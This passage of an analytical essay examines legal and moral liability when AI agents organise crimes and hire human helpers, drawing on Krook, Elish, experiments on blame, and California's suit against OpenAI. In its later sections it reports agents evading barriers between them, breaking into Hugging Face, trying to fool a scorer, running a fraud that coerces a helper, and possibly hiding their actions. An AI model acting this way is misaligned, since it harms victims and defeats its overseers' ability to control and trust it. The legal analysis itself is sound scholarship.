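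Compensation works differently because the total is limited. A victim who lost £15,000 should get £15,000 back, so whatever the developer pays reduces what the contractor has to pay. Under English law, if two wrongdoers have caused the same damage, the victim can normally claim the whole amount from either, and the one who pays can then seek a contribution from the other. A court could make the developer pay most of the compensation because of its part in the damage, and still find the contractor guilty of fraud.

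### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which over a third of one reactor's core melted. The operators thought the reactor was getting too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled it. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times*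 blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

The operators' actions made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't claim they did nothing wrong. She objects that people looked at those actions in isolation and paid too little attention to the designers, managers and regulators who had left the operators with bad information.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. According to the police, she had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had decided to rely on one person to do it. The result is unsatisfactory because Uber did not face a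 criminal charge alongside the driver.

A hired helper could easily become a crumple zone. As Krook points out, when the user can't be identified, the helper may be the only person the police can identify, and they will have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the helper responsible. If the agent that hired the helper also breaks into a hospital's network, the helper may be the only available defendant for that as well.

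However, the idea applies only to people who had little control over the harm, and the contractor in month 4 has complete control over whether to open another account. A guilty helper may complain that richer and more powerful people have escaped blame, which is a good reason to pursue those people but doesn't make the helper innocent.

### Krook's table for a misaligned agent

Krook examines five situations in which an AI agent organises a crime, to find gaps in the law. The closest to the contractor's is the "misaligned agent", which set up the pyramid scheme described earlier without its user intending a crime. For each party, Krook asks whether they did something that contributed to the crime and whether they had the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires.

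| Party | What they did | Guilty mind | Criminally liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the agent a task | None | No |
| AI agent | Committed or coordinated the crime | Not applicable | No |
| Developer | Built the agent | None | No |
| Hired helper | Assisted in the crime | Depends on what they knew | Depends on what they knew |

The helper is the only person here whom a court might convict, yet has the least power over the AI agent. If the helper knew nothing, nobody is liable. Krook thinks this is unjust to the victims, and that without liability nothing deters the next crime.

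He counts 20 outcomes, one for each party in each of the five situations. In one outcome the party is clearly liable, because the user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine the party isn't liable. These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, which can't be convicted in any situation, and because a crime can still be punished when one of the parties is innocent. A more informative measure is how often somebody is certain to be liable. This is true in one of the five situations, and in the other four liability depends on what the people involved knew or intended.

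The table also understates the possible responsibility of users and developers. "None" is right if they took care, but a user who saw odd payments arriving and chose not to investigate could be guilty in the same way as a wilfully blind helper. The table also omits the website that introduced the contractor to the agent. Such a site takes the payments, often has the workers' identities on record, and could refuse to list any agent without an identified owner.

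### Intent-based and strict liability

Krook proposes to fill the gaps with two kinds of law. One is intent-based offences, which punish people for something they did on purpose. He suggests making it an offence for users to knowingly jailbreak an AI, meaning to bypass its safety measures. This would be useful against a user who jailbreaks an agent and loses control of it. But it would not help with the misaligned agent, which nobody jailbroke, and Krook acknowledges that it could catch researchers who jailbreak AIs for good reasons.

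Strict liability applies even to people who intended no harm and took reasonable care. Krook would impose it on developers for risks to society as a whole, by analogy with companies that make dangerous chemicals. For users, he borrows from the law on dangerous animals. A keeper who knows that an animal is dangerous is liable for the harm it does if it escapes, and the same could apply to a user who releases an agent with a record of breaking rules. He notes that this wouldn't cover an agent that had never misbehaved before.

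For companies, he also considers an Australian approach, under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. Thousands of people may work on an AI model without any one of them intending or foreseeing a crime. A court could still find the company reckless if its process for releasing agents included hardly any testing.

Krook's paper is less consistent about hired helpers. In the introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, but in the detailed discussion of helpers, Krook argues only for the knowledge test and the duty of care described earlier.

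The contractor's case shows how little strict liability would add.

| Stage | Under existing rules | What strict liability would change |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1, careful | Innocent | The contractor becomes guilty |
| Month 1, careless | Probably not guilty of the fraud | The contractor becomes guilty, as they also would under a new offence of negligence |
| Month 2 | Knows of the fraud, and duress probably fails unless there was a threat of serious violence | Little, unless it also removed the defence of duress |
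| Month 4 | Guilty | Nothing |
| Month 6 | Guilty | Nothing |

The only additional contractors strict liability would cover are those who checked the company, charged an ordinary rate and had no reason for suspicion. Krook might reply that he means to cover only risks that everyone knows about. But if the test is whether an ordinary person would have recognised the risk, it is a test of carelessness, and calling it that would be clearer.

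Supporters could say that strict liability makes people more careful and saves prosecutors from having to prove what a helper knew or intended. That reasoning suits a chemical company, which can install better valves, buy insurance and raise its prices. A worker who earns €9 for walking in circles in Porto can do none of these. To avoid all risk of liability, the worker would have to refuse every job from an AI, and even that might not be enough on sites with unreliable labels. Honest people would leave such work to desperate and reckless people, whom a harmful agent would prefer to hire.

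Strict liability would also discourage innocent helpers from going to the police. If opening the accounts in month 1 was already a crime, the contractor can't report the agent in month 2 without confessing to that crime, which the agent can also threaten to expose. The law should make reporting as easy as possible, because a helper who comes forward early may be the only witness to what the agent is doing.

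A limited civil duty is easier to justify. An innocent contractor, like a coerced one, could be required to return fees paid from the victims' money without being treated as a criminal. For serious carelessness, a fine in proportion to the fault would be fairer than a conviction for fraud.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold the AI's developer responsible. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging that it was serious but not that the company was at fault.

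Matthias thought the makers of learning machines would be unable to foresee what their machines would do. On that point, OpenAI's own account of events helps the state. Its engineers had wiped one of the agents' message boards before the attack, so the company had evidence that its agents could get round the barriers between them. It was also running a test that encouraged them to hack.

OpenAI could answer that messages between agents are very different from an attack on another company, and that nobody expected one to lead to the other. This might not be enough in an ordinary negligence case, because usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. A developer can also argue that it followed accepted professional practice. Krook notes that English courts allow this defence only if the practice stands up to logical scrutiny, so a developer can't excuse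 carelessness by showing that the rest of the industry is equally careless.

The suit is simpler in one respect than Krook's case of the misaligned agent, because OpenAI both built the agents and set them to work. There was no separate user to blame, and no person is known to have knowingly helped them. Even if California wins, the result will give little guidance on how to treat a hired helper. If someone at Hugging Face had taken a bribe to let the agents in, that person would have been guilty however bad OpenAI's safeguards were.

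### How people divide blame in experiments

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a harmful mistake when the human worked with an AI than with another human. One might have expected people to blame the machine, especially when that would excuse them. In four experiments, 1,801 participants each read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some of the applicants. The story did not show which member had caused it. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI. Participants then rated a human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, some imagining that they were that person and others judging somebody else.

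The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between the groups with how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Study | Participants | Person judged | With an AI | With a human | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Other | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 | 0.71 |
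| 2, minor harm | | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 across both versions | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 | 0.46 |

People held the human more responsible than the AI in every comparison, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, since it works within limits that others have set, and their second study supports that explanation. The studies used hypothetical cases and were not preregistered, but getting the same result in four samples is fairly good evidence that the effect exists.

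This result is also worrying for helpers. Participants may be right that an AI is less responsible than a human colleague would be. But that doesn't mean the human helper did anything more, and nothing in the story suggested it. Participants seem to have shifted the responsibility the AI couldn't bear onto the person beside it, as if the total had to stay the same.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money and registered their main predictions in advance. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or GPT-4, urging them to be selfish or generous. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then punish the decision-makers. Each participant in this sample had 70 points and could spend up to 20, and every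 point spent took three from the decision-maker.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous, from an AI | 6.03 |

People treated selfish advice as a partial excuse for the person who received it. They reduced the punishment by about a fifth, with no detectable difference between advice from a human and advice from an AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.022 for receiving selfish advice rather than none, and below 0.001 for whether that advice came from a human or an AI.

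The same people did hold human advisers slightly more responsible than AI advisers. On a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's responsibility) to 100 (all the adviser's), selfish choices that followed selfish advice scored 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI. The difference is tiny (effect size 0.002), and the researchers had not planned the comparison. Leib and colleagues also point out that their scale may have led people to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. It did not let people answer that the adviser and the decision-maker were both fully responsible.

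These two studies are compatible. Leib and colleagues told people exactly who had made the selfish choice, whereas in the loan cases nobody knew who had made the mistake. People may judge a helper fairly when they know what the helper did, and blame the human by default when they don't. The contractor therefore benefits from a clear record of who did what, though a guilty helper may benefit from an unclear one if a jury is unwilling to guess.

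A third experiment, in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), measured how responsible people feel. In it, 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

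People with only one available action felt much less responsible than the rest. The overall difference between the groups was large, with an effect size of about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 (test statistic H = 98.87). Having two, four or six options made no significant difference, so people seem to have needed only one real alternative to feel responsible. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change between the groups, but the results section reports a much smaller difference (H = 11.35, effect size about 0.04). Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

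These participants could also reject every action, but that wouldn't have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. An agent that tells the contractor exactly which bank to use and what to write on the form may create the same feeling that there is nothing to decide. But the contractor has a real choice in month 4, because refusing keeps at least that account out of the fraud.

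### Errors an assessor should watch for

An assessor who finds no guilty human behind an AI may judge the helper more harshly without noticing it. To check for this, the assessor can imagine that the police have arrested a person who planned the whole fraud, while everything about the helper stays the same. If the helper now seems much less guilty, the first judgement probably included blame that belonged to nobody, or to someone else. The same check can reveal a judgement that is too lenient. If a helper seems nearly innocent because the developer was reckless, the helper should seem no more guilty if the developer turns out to have been careful.

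Signatures can also mislead, because a name on a form shows who signed it but not whether that person understood or controlled what followed. Companies sometimes make a person responsible for approving an AI's decisions but give them only a few seconds for each. An assessor should ask what that person could have found out in the time, and whether anyone would have listened if they had objected. The same questions apply to a hired helper whom an AI agent has made the director of a company on paper.

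Records can also mislead an assessor about who contributed most. Investigators may have the contractor's messages but not the developer's test results because the contractor's phone was easier to seize. Before deciding, the assessor should ask for evidence about the people missing from the file. Helpers' feelings are a poor guide too, since some people feel terribly guilty when they did nothing wrong, and others who are guilty feel that they had no choice.

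### Whether to hold the AI itself responsible

One option is to hold the agent responsible if it did the planning. Some philosophers, including List, think this could make sense morally, and a future machine might meet List's conditions for responsibility. Robert Sparrow disagreed in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that nobody can be responsible without being open to punishment, and that we can't punish a machine because it can't suffer in the way punishment requires.

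Krook makes a similar argument about the law. If a court punishes one copy of an agent, the user can open a new window and start another. If it punishes the whole model, it also punishes millions of copies that did nothing wrong. Agents also have no bodies to lock up. Krook compares them to psychopaths, who may promise to do better without feeling guilt.

These are good reasons to think that prison or shame won't work on an AI, but weaker reasons to think an AI can't be guilty. A murderer who dies before the trial can't be punished but still did wrong, and courts convict human psychopaths, partly to protect the public. Treating all AI systems as indifferent to right and wrong also goes too far, because a few of OpenAI's agents refused on ethical grounds to join the Hugging Face attack.

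Others want legal responsibility for AI without settling whether it has a mind, and Krook describes several of their proposals. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties because they think systems that can understand the law should have to follow it. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor suggest a separate system of penalties to deter agents. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal body that would group all of a user's agents and tie them to an identified human. It could sign contracts, hold money and pay fines, and a court could bankrupt it.

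Deterrence might work on agents that predict the consequences of their actions, but it could also lead them to hide what they do. The agents in the July attack expected a scorer to check their work, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. An agent that can copy itself and delete its own records may be much better at hiding than a human criminal.

The algorithmic corporation is the most practical of these ideas because companies already have legal duties without having feelings, so the AI wouldn't need to feel anything either. The main danger is that a user could set one up with no money in it and escape liability for a fraud by letting it take the blame. The owner should therefore have to set aside money or buy insurance to cover the agents' liabilities before they start work, as drivers in many countries must insure a car before driving it on the road.

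None of this would reduce the contractor's blame, since the machine's guilt doesn't excuse the people who help it. But it could matter a great deal to the victims, because the contractor has probably spent the fees by the time the police arrive, and an insured owner could still repay what the agent took.
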